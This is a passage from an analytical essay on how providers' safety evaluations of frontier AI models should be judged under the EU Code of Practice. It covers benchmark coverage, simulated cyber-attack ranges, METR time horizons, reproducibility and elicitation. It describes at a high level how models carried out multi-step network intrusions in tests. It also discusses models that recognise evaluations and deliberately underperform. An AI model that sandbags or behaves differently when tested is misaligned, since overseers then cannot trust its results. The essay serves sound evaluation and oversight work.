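Problems at the third step are failures of internal validity, and fixing them does not fix problems at the other steps. For example, an accurate score does not help if the test measures an irrelevant skill. The novice laboratory trial required a shorter chain of inference than a quiz because participants did the laboratory work themselves, though with harmless materials. Its results would not carry over to a scenario with trained biologists.

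A supervisor can check most of this chain on paper if the provider wrote it down. A provider that chooses a convenient test first can easily write a scenario to fit it, so a supervisor should ask for the dates of both. The records that signatories keep under Measure 10.1 also cover the key decisions in their risk assessment, which should help establish which came first.

### What public benchmarks cover

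General benchmarks often fail at the step from scenario to skill because their makers designed them for other purposes. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured this mismatch. The study reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, chose five benchmarks that the companies commonly reported, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

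The researchers checked which of 13 capabilities and nine propensities each question tested. They took these categories from the Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk in Appendix 1.3. The final Code lists 14 capabilities and ten propensities. The paper merges two kinds of misalignment and has no category for capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights.

The researchers used a language model to sort the questions. To choose the model, they labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand and compared the labels of three models with their own. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them most closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so they used it on the full set.

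On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, meaning to present false information as fact, and 31.2% tested unreliable performance. A question could count towards more than one category. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automating AI research, or the two propensities that concern how a model deals with other AI systems. The researchers then decided which categories relate to each of the Code's four specified risks and added up the questions.

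| Specified risk | Questions counted towards it | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (knowledge of such weapons) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber skills) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evading oversight, self-replication, AI research) |

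The high figure for manipulation is misleading because almost all the questions behind it concern hallucination and social bias, and a model that never invents a fact could still be very good at manipulating people. In the loss-of-control row, 813 of the 844 questions concern misalignment, but most of these test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, which does not show whether a model would resist being switched off.

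The study's limits affect how a supervisor should use it. It covers six public benchmarks, and the choice of six affects the result. The researchers left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that was on their own list of benchmarks in use and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported, so the figure of 17 understates what those companies tested. They also left out coding benchmarks, which have some bearing on cyber attacks and automated AI research, and they did not count confidential tests by outside groups such as METR because these are not public. Counting questions also gives quizzes more weight, since a simulated attack that takes a person 20 hours would count as one item.

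Using a model as judge adds another uncertainty. The judge put 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam under "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", and exactly as many under hallucination, which is hard to believe of difficult questions written by experts. Such errors inflate coverage, so they do not weaken the claim of a gap. The judge could also have missed questions that belong in the categories it left empty. The agreement scores reveal little about this, because the sample of 597 probably contained few or no examples from those categories. Still, it would be surprising if exam questions and common-sense puzzles tested self-replication. The safest reading is that a provider cannot rest its case for cyber offence, weapons or loss of control on the general benchmarks in its public reports. This does not settle whether suitable tests exist elsewhere.

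Progress since then has been uneven. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for evaluating language models, AI agents and multimodal systems, and map it to EU requirements. It assesses an agent's whole trajectory and gives the agent the lowest safety rating if 20% or more of its actions are unsafe. For language models, it still draws on many public benchmarks, including three of the six that Prandi and colleagues examined, and it has yet to be validated in practice. Purpose-built tests have done more to close the gap, especially in cyber offence.

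### "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, first assessed models' cyber skills through chat and then through capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute moved on to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, because the challenges lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI used risk modelling to guide the design of the ranges.

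One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. It has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines, work out how unfamiliar software functions and establish further access. The attack has 32 steps, which the designers grouped into nine milestones, and the model earns credit for partial progress. It uses a standard agent program with the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system popular with security testers, and some other cyber tools. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

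The range clearly tests the step from skill to task better than isolated challenges do, because real attacks require an intruder to chain many actions together over a long period. AISI also documents how the range differs from reality, much as the Code's glossary suggests. It has no active defenders and lacks the defensive tools that companies often have, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The network is small, and the attacker already has initial access to it. Ghanem described defensive tooling as part of the institute's approach in February 2025, but the ranges it used a year later to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had none.

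Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack from start to finish, though not in every run. AISI concluded that the model is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once it has access to the network. The completed runs are strong evidence for this because the model carried out the attack itself. AISI added that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A completed run also does not show that the model could get into the network, avoid notice throughout the attack, or recover after a defender had locked it out, and it does not give the probability that a real attack would succeed. The designers of the range built a complete path to the database, and a real network may not contain one.

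In other ways, the range is harder than a real attack. A real attacker can step in when the model gets stuck, and can try hundreds of companies and pursue only the weakest. A well-funded attacker can also use more than 100 million tokens, and AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond that limit. A provider that discounted a completed run because the range has no defenders would therefore have to address these differences too.

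Failed runs are harder to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control technology. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacks on industrial systems. It had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the run did not show what it could do in the industrial part. A newer version of the model later completed the range.

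As models succeed on undefended ranges, the ranges become less useful for distinguishing the strongest models. AISI plans ranges with monitoring, software that detects intruders on individual machines, and staff who respond to attacks as they happen. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, also consider such defences necessary, but note that these tests cost much more to build and that the outcome depends on the defenders' skill. A provider would therefore have to report how skilled the defenders were.

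Evaluators can also test models on real systems. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy (a full version for trying out changes) of its own research platform, a defended cloud system that wasn't built as a puzzle. The search turned up several real faults, including one that would let an attacker impersonate other users. However, AISI's own engineers and security staff ran the search, so the result shows what models can find in a real system with expert help, not how well an unaided model could break in.

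### When later developments undermine a result

A test that is a fair proxy when a provider runs it can become a poor one within a few months. Under Measure 7.6, certain grounds oblige a signatory to repeat its full assessment and update its Model Report, which sets out its case to the AI Office. These grounds include developments that "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations conducted". One example would be a real attack in which a model did something its test had suggested it could not do. Another would be research showing that scores on a cyber range do not carry over to defended networks.

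A development triggers the duty to update the Model Report only if it materially undermines the provider's case for accepting the risk, so a flaw in a test that played little part in that case may change nothing. A supervisor therefore needs to know which results the case depends on. Measure 7.2 helps by requiring the Model Report to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A provider might write that its case fails if the model, or one like it, completes an attack on a defended range. If that happens, it is itself a listed ground for an update, which leaves much less to dispute. If the provider writes only that its case would fail after "significant new evidence", later disputes will be about what counts as significant.

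The deadline is loose. A signatory should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for one, which could benefit a company that doesn't look for them. Measure 3.5 limits this problem by requiring monitoring after release, partly to find out whether an update is necessary. Its suggested methods include collecting user feedback and searching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model.

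Tests of cyber offence can quickly become outdated. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. At that pace, the tasks become about 2.4 times as long in the six months between regular updates, so a range that separated strong models from weak ones in one report may no longer do so in the next.

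### Calibrating against events that have not happened

A more basic objection to the Code's standard is that no provider can make its tests "suitably calibrated" for the catastrophes that matter most. Calibrating a test requires comparing its scores with outcomes, and no such data exist for these catastrophes. For example, no one knows what score on a biology test corresponds to a given chance of an engineered epidemic, because there are no AI-assisted epidemics to compare scores with.

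The objection is strongest for biological weapons and loss of control. It is weaker for cyber offence, because real attacks are common and investigators can study them. AISI intends to track how AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities perform on real systems, which would provide the comparison needed for calibration. For the rarer harms, providers have to rely on indirect evidence. They can measure a proxy, such as work with a harmless virus. They can also ask experts how much a given skill would help an attacker, although experts greatly overestimated how many people would succeed in the novice laboratory trial. Monitoring after release can reveal misuse on a smaller scale, and the safety margin is meant to cover some of the remaining error.

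The Code also begins to create a track record for providers' assessments. It lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among its examples of what the safety margin should reflect. Measure 1.1 requires providers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached, and the AI Office can later check those estimates against what happened. A provider whose models repeatedly reach a tier a year earlier than it forecast is underestimating them and should widen its margin. This helps calibrate the provider's judgement about capabilities, but not about the link between capabilities and actual harm.

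Manheim answers the objection more generally in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*. He argues that even bad evaluations give some information, especially if the people who receive it understand what the test measured, and that the usual alternative is to rely on impressions or let the industry regulate itself. This is a good reason to test but a weaker reason to accept a provider's conclusion that a model is safe, because an uncalibrated test is much better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it cannot. A completed attack on an undefended network shows that the model can carry one out, but a failed attack may result from a poor set-up or an unlucky choice of task.

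The Code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the scientific data. Applied to external validity, the principle would mean that the more a provider relies on a reassuring result, the more justification it needs. Someone still has to judge how wide the safety margin should be, because there are no outcomes against which to calibrate a formula. The AI Office can ask the provider which differences between test and reality the margin covers, and how much it has allowed for each.

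## Reproducibility, or whether others get the same result

A test result is reproducible if others who repeat the test in the same way get the same result, allowing for chance. The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain "consistent model evaluation results" from the same input data, computational techniques, code and conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can validate, reproduce or improve on them. Language models produce their output partly at random, so two runs rarely match exactly, and the word "consistent" leaves room for that. The Code sets no limit on how far apart two results may be, so a provider that claims reproducibility should state how much difference it will accept before anyone repeats the test.

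One of the glossary's three examples of evidence is a successful peer review or a reproduction by an independent third party. Reproduction is the stronger evidence because it shows whether someone else gets the same result, whereas a peer reviewer usually judges the method from a description of the test.

Another is the secure release to the AI Office of "adequate amounts" of the evaluation's data, code, documentation, computing environment and elicitation techniques. This lets the AI Office repeat a test, but doesn't prove that anyone has. The Code does not define "adequate amounts". Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024), a reply to a consultation by the US AI Safety Institute, criticised a similar gap in American draft guidelines. The guidelines asked for a description of each evaluation "in enough detail to reproduce it" without clarifying what that meant. A workable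 standard would be that an engineer who had no part in building the test can run it from the released material without asking the provider for help.

The last is the use of public interfaces, technical standards and tools. Anyone who pays for access can check a score that a provider obtained through its public interface. However, the public usually gets the model with its safeguards on, whereas evaluation teams get the version with the fewest safeguards under Appendix 3.4. An outsider may therefore get a much lower score than the one the provider correctly reported, because the public model refuses some requests.

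### The same test again, or a new test

Re-running a test shows whether the provider's procedure produces the result it reported, while a new test with different tasks shows whether the finding depends on the tasks the provider chose. The Code's definition of reproducibility covers only the re-run, but a supervisor will want the answers to both questions.

METR did some of each when it revised its time horizons, the task lengths that models complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved from its own test software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. METR's original estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes). To see how much the software mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. The table gives the 50% time horizon in minutes for three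 of them.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate fell by about 7% with the new software and then rose by about 19% with the new tasks. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate, which had a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The drop for o3 is harder to attribute to chance. When METR compared scores task by task, o3 and an older model, GPT-4o, did significantly better under Vivaria, probably because Vivaria's scaffold (the software around the model) helped them perform slightly better. Rerunning the same questions with a different scaffold therefore does not repeat the test under the same conditions.

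Estimates for other models changed more. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most new estimates lay within the old intervals, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because 155 of the old tasks stayed in the new set, some in revised form. METR's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons, based on models since 2023, also fell from 165 days to 131. A provider that uses this trend to forecast when its models will reach a risk tier would have had to move its forecast earlier, even though most of the individual results were roughly reproduced.

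### Reproducible and still wrong

Anyone who repeated METR's calculation in February 2026 with METR's code and data would have got the same time horizons, but those for the strongest models were too high because of a mistake in the calculation. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March.

METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task depends on how long the task takes a person. If *t* is that time, the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). The number *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that best fit the model's results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting program also penalized large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat. Strong models succeed at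 most tasks, and there are few long tasks to show where they start to fail, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figure of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 predates this correction.

METR then tried other defensible ways of analysing the same data. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours after the correction, reasonable curves gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better record, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. Most of the alternative estimates were within METR's wide intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis decisions.

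A supervisor who receives only the final figure cannot discover problems of this kind, and a successful re-run would wrongly reassure them. They need the results for each task and the analysis code. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR publishes both but keeps most of the tasks private, so outsiders can redo the analysis but can't repeat the test. The online post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* offers an alternative statistical model. A statistician who does some work with METR replied that they had built something similar and agreed with the post's approach to the 80% horizon.

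Faulty tasks cause the same problem as faulty analysis. The SWE-bench Verified tests that rejected correct solutions would do so again in any lab that ran them.

### What stops a re-run

Six obstacles often prevent others from repeating a test. A provider can remove or reduce most of them by keeping the right records.

| Obstacle | Record that would help |
|---|---|
| Outputs vary by chance | The number of runs, the outcome of each run and an interval around the score |
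| The provider has retired or silently changed the model | An exact version identifier, the dates of the test and an archived copy of the model |
| The test questions are secret | A sealed copy with a trusted body, and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change |
| The material is classified | A signed account from a cleared tester of the version, method and scoring rule, with results from an unclassified proxy test |
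| Nobody recorded the scaffold settings | The scaffold's code, prompts and tools, and the limits on time and tokens |
| A re-run costs too much | Complete logs of the original runs, so that a checker can recompute the score and repeat only a sample |

Problems with model versions are common. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series, partly because some were no longer publicly available. In other cases, a model is still available but its name covers more than one version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that this partly explained why people disagreed about whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was far better at cyber attacks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or hardly better. An early version was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 was much stronger. Under the Code's glossary, too, a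 single "model" can have many versions, so a provider that reports only the name has not identified which version it tested.

Others may also fail to reproduce a result if a limit used in the test isn't recorded. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates time horizons for cyber tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It reports that without this limit, the latest models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. Someone who ran the same model on the same tasks without knowing about the limit would get a very different result.

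Even with good records, repeating an evaluation takes a lot of time and computing. METR makes six attempts at each task, or roughly 1,000 runs per model. In theory this takes about a day, but it usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious runs. Appendix 3.4 requires a computing budget that allows for re-runs, but only for the team that conducts the evaluation, not for someone who wants to check it later.

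The Code's record-keeping rules don't fully solve these problems either. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model's release. It does not mention archiving the model or a working copy of the test environment, so a fully documented test could still be impossible to rerun.

### Three runs in ten, then six

Results for Claude Mythos Preview from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much a result can vary when the number of runs is small. In April 2026, AISI reported that the model had completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 runs. In May, it reported that a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10. A supervisor who saw both figures reported for "Claude Mythos Preview" might think that one was wrong or that the model had become twice as dangerous.

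The intervals and the test below are calculations from AISI's published counts, not AISI's own results. They assume that the runs of each version are independent and have the same chance of success.

- For 3 of 10, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. At a true success rate of 7%, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and at 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare.
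- For 6 of 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%.
- Fisher's exact test compares the two counts directly. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded, and there are 167,960 ways to choose which nine. In 31,060 of these, the older version has three successes or fewer, and in as many again it has six or more. If the versions were equally capable, a split at least as uneven as the real one would therefore occur with probability 62,120 / 167,960, or about 0.37.

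The counts alone therefore give little reason to think that the versions differ. To reach the usual 5% significance level, the newer version would have had to succeed in 9 of its 10 runs, since even 8 would have given a p-value of about 0.07. But the test doesn't show that the versions are equally capable. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found the April version well ahead of the early one, which is much better evidence of improvement than three extra successes on one range.

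Distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60% with 80% power would take roughly 40 runs of each version, which could use 8 billion tokens at up to 100 million per run. Reporting how many of the 32 steps each run completed is an option that needs less compute. AISI found that the older version completed 22 steps on average. With the step count for each run, a supervisor could compare versions more precisely than by counting only complete successes.

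How much the uncertainty matters depends on the provider's risk tier. If the tier is "can complete the attack without help", both reports support the same conclusion. An attacker with a 30% success rate and ten attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time, and even at the bottom of the older version's interval, the chance would be about one half. If the tier is "succeeds in most attempts", the older version falls below it and the newer one above it, although the counts give little evidence that the two versions differ. A supervisor should be suspicious of a provider that places its model just below such a tier based on ten runs.

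Results can differ slightly even when the same testers evaluate a model of the same name. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI at first found that GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 runs, but its May post gave 3 of 10. AISI's April post put Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on expert-level tasks at 73%, while Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later AISI figure of 68.6%. Chance could easily explain differences this small, and so could a new scoring decision, different tasks or another version of the model. Identifying the cause would require the records of the individual runs.

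### How much to give the regulator

The simplest solution would be for providers to give the AI Office everything it needs to repeat their tests. The AI Office could then vary the prompts, look for faulty tasks, redo the analysis and compare providers under the same conditions. It would also keep the material if a provider retired a model or dismantled a test environment.

Providers have three main objections. The first is commercial secrecy, since a scaffold can take months of engineering work. This is the weakest objection because the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act cover information that signatories send under the chapter, and the glossary calls for secure release to the AI Office, not publication.

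Security is a more serious concern. The package for a biological weapons test could contain dangerous questions, their answers, and the most effective techniques for getting a model to help. A regulator that collected these packages from every provider would become an attractive target for spies and criminals. It would be safer for AI Office staff to inspect such a test on an isolated machine at the provider's premises and take away only a digital fingerprint of the files and the results.

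The third objection is that test questions might leak into training data. METR's results show how hard it is to interpret a score once some of the questions are public. About 15% of its tasks are publicly available, and without them the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones that made most of the difference. METR suspects that the model is good at that type of task and that a few tasks can have a large effect on the estimate. That explanation is plausible, but the question of leakage would not have arisen if all the tasks had been private.

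This objection is weaker for a provider's own tests. The provider already has the questions, so giving the AI Office a copy creates no new risk that the provider's models will learn them. The risk is greater for tests that outside evaluators use on several companies' models, because those questions are useful only as long as no provider has them. The evaluators could give such tests directly to the AI Office.

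The AI Office doesn't need the full package for every test. It could ask for run-by-run logs and analysis code for all evaluations in the risk assessment, and for a working copy of a test only if a different result would have changed the provider's decision to release the model. It would also need the version of the model that the provider tested, and it can demand access to the model for its own evaluations.

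## Elicitation, or whether the test brought out what the model can do

A test can be accurate, realistic and reproducible and still understate what the model can do. If a task needs ten million tokens and the evaluator stops every run after one million, the model will fail each time anyone repeats the test with that limit. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test did not bring it out, while a high score is good evidence of ability once the evaluator has ruled out leaked answers and cheating.

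In safety testing, a low score suits the provider. A provider that advertises its model's programming skills will look for the tools, prompts and time limits that get the best results. It has no such incentive when it tests whether the model helps people make biological weapons. A supervisor can therefore compare the set-up behind the benchmarks in a launch announcement with the set-up of the risk evaluations. If the provider gave the model a large token budget and a well-made scaffold for programming but a bare prompt and one attempt for the cyber tests, it should have to explain the difference.

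Small shortfalls can combine into a large one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with nine factors, including tools, scaffolding and reasoning. If each factor retained 95% of the model's ability and the losses were independent, the test would show 63% of that ability. At 90% each, it would show 39%. In practice the factors interact, and a good choice in one can make up for a poor choice in another. The paper's audit of academic publications also found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, disclose whether the reasoning was on. Measure 3.1 of the Code lists literature reviews among the ways to gather background information on a risk, so a provider that uses published results may be relying on weak tests.

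### The two floors in Appendix 3.2

The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes the aim of elicitation as accurately measuring the full range of capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects that "can likely be attained". Evaluators therefore need to pursue only the abilities that somebody could probably obtain, not every conceivable one.

Appendix 3.2 requires providers to use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their elicitation must also at least match what the relevant misuse actors could do and the context in which they expect people to use the model.

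The misuse floor depends on the risk scenarios the provider writes under Measure 2.2. A provider whose only cyber scenario involves a teenager with a free account has a low floor, so a supervisor has to examine the scenario before the test. The use-context floor is harder to lower. It covers products the provider plans or is considering. It also covers existing products that use similar models, if the provider knows of them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model. So a company that sells only a bare model, but knows that customers run rival models inside coding agents, has to test its model inside such an agent.

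The floors matter even when a provider uses a state-of-the-art technique, which will usually exceed what a criminal can manage. A provider could use an excellent technique and still give the model few attempts or tokens. The floors also govern how many attempts, how many tokens and which tools the test should allow, and the state of the art in research does not settle these.

The appendix names six levers as examples.

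| Lever | What it changes | How a weak setting hides ability |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute | The tokens, reasoning and attempts that the model may use | The run ends before the model has finished a long task |
| Rate limits | How many requests the model can handle in a given time | Runs stall or time out, and the scorer counts them as failures |
| Scaffolding | The software that manages memory, planning and repeated steps | The model loses track of what it has already found |
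| Tools | Whether the model can run code, search or operate other programs | The model has to guess at results it could have checked |
| Fine-tuning | The model itself, through further training | Refusals or lack of practice look like inability |
| Prompt engineering | The instructions and examples the model receives | The model misreads the task or answers in the wrong form |

Rate limits and timeouts are the easiest problems to overlook because they look like technical faults. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes a simple remedy, which was to limit each call to the model to 90 minutes and re-run every attempt that hit the limit.

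Fine-tuning differs from the other elicitation methods because evaluators score a version of the model that may not exist outside the test. That is the right version to test if misuse actors could do the same training, for example because the provider publishes the model's parameters or sells a fine-tuning service.

### How much the budget matters

Researchers have measured the effect of test-time compute more thoroughly than that of the other levers. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, with a budget below 30 million. The length of cyber task that the strongest models complete with 80% reliability rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million.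 If a provider had set a risk tier at tasks that take a person one working day, the token limit alone would have determined whether the model reached it.

The limit also affects forecasts. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in these task lengths was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A provider that tests with small budgets may therefore expect its next model to reach a tier later than it will.

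A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's cyber tasks and METR's programming tasks, the tokens needed for a success rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. This matters for the Code because several of its risk scenarios are about long autonomous work.

More compute does not always help. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The best way to divide the compute also depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one long attempt with several shorter ones with the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks in which the model works in a persistent software environment and builds on its earlier steps. A provider that uses one budget rule for all its risk evaluations will therefore fail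 to bring out the model's full capabilities in some of them.

Cost is a weaker reason for low token limits than it may seem. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The total for an evaluation is higher because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each.

AISI and the security company Irregular suggest choosing a sensible limit by calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget where it is lowest is a good guide to what a cost-conscious attacker would spend, but not to the most a model can do, since the model may solve the hardest tasks only with much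 larger budgets.

### Five tries or twenty

If a model completes a task in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^*k*. This is 41% for 5 attempts and 88% for 20. Evaluators call a score that counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds "pass@5". The same model can thus score 10%, 41% or 88% with 1, 5 or 20 attempts, and each score is correct for a user who makes that many attempts and can recognise a success.

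Both assumptions need checking. A 10% average over 100 tasks could mean that the model has a 10% chance of solving each task, in which case five tries at each would solve about 41 of them. It could also mean that the model always solves ten tasks and never solves the other ninety, in which case extra tries would not help. A supervisor needs the results for each task to tell these cases apart.

Whether a user can recognise success depends on the risk. A model can often check for itself whether an exploit works, but a beginner who receives 20 different laboratory protocols may have no idea which one works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested the effect of feedback by telling models in one condition whether each answer was correct and in the other only that the answer had been saved. The feedback helped most on SWE-Bench Pro and on the expert questions of Humanity's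 Last Exam. Someone trying to misuse a model would often have no such feedback on questions of expert knowledge, so a score obtained with it could overstate the danger.

The number of tries should therefore depend on the scenario. Someone who searches for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can try as often as they can afford, and 20 runs at AISI's average cost come to $200. The Code's glossary describes the outside attackers relevant to a provider's own security as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to EUR 1 million. A provider that assumes a similar group in its misuse scenario can hardly justify stopping at five tries. Someone attacking a live network may have fewer tries because each failure may alert the defenders. In biology, one try can take weeks of laboratory work and scarce materials, so a small number may be realistic even for a determined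 actor.

Small tests are especially misleading when the model never succeeds. The following figures are calculations for one task with independent attempts.

- After five failures in five attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level.
- After 100 failures in 100 attempts, it could be 3%, which would give an attacker with 20 tries a 45% chance of at least one success.
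- To show that an attacker with 20 tries has less than a 5% chance, a provider would need about 1,170 attempts without a success.

Few providers will run a thousand attempts at a long task. They can instead make the task easier, by dividing it into steps or giving the model a hint, and measure how often the model succeeds. A model that fails even with substantial help is much less likely to succeed without it.

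### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. The score reflects how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives results for one model on two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

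| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are not directly comparable because they come from different reasoning settings, although the gap is still about 36 points when both use "max". More importantly, the harnesses have different purposes. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which suits comparisons between models. The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was a Standard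 harness score.

OpenAI had already complained about the effect in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at that time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support it.

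The higher score is the relevant one for Appendix 3.2, because OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so they are part of the expected use context. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous skill, and the gap between the scores may be smaller on other tests. But if a provider tested a dangerous skill on a generic scaffold without its own products' memory features, the test would not meet the appendix's minimum standard, however rigorous the rest of it was.

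In the Standard harness column, Astra scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort but 35.2% with none. More reasoning does not always raise the score, so an evaluator has to try several settings rather than assume the highest is best.

### Models that hold back

The glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. A model that merely recognises a test isn't deceiving anyone under this definition, but recognition can still spoil the result, particularly when the test measures propensities. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test may behave differently in ordinary use, even without any intent to mislead.

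Evaluators usually measure test awareness by looking for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of such remarks had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. The rate is a lower limit on awareness, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Part of the rise could come from the model commenting more on its situation rather than noticing tests more often.

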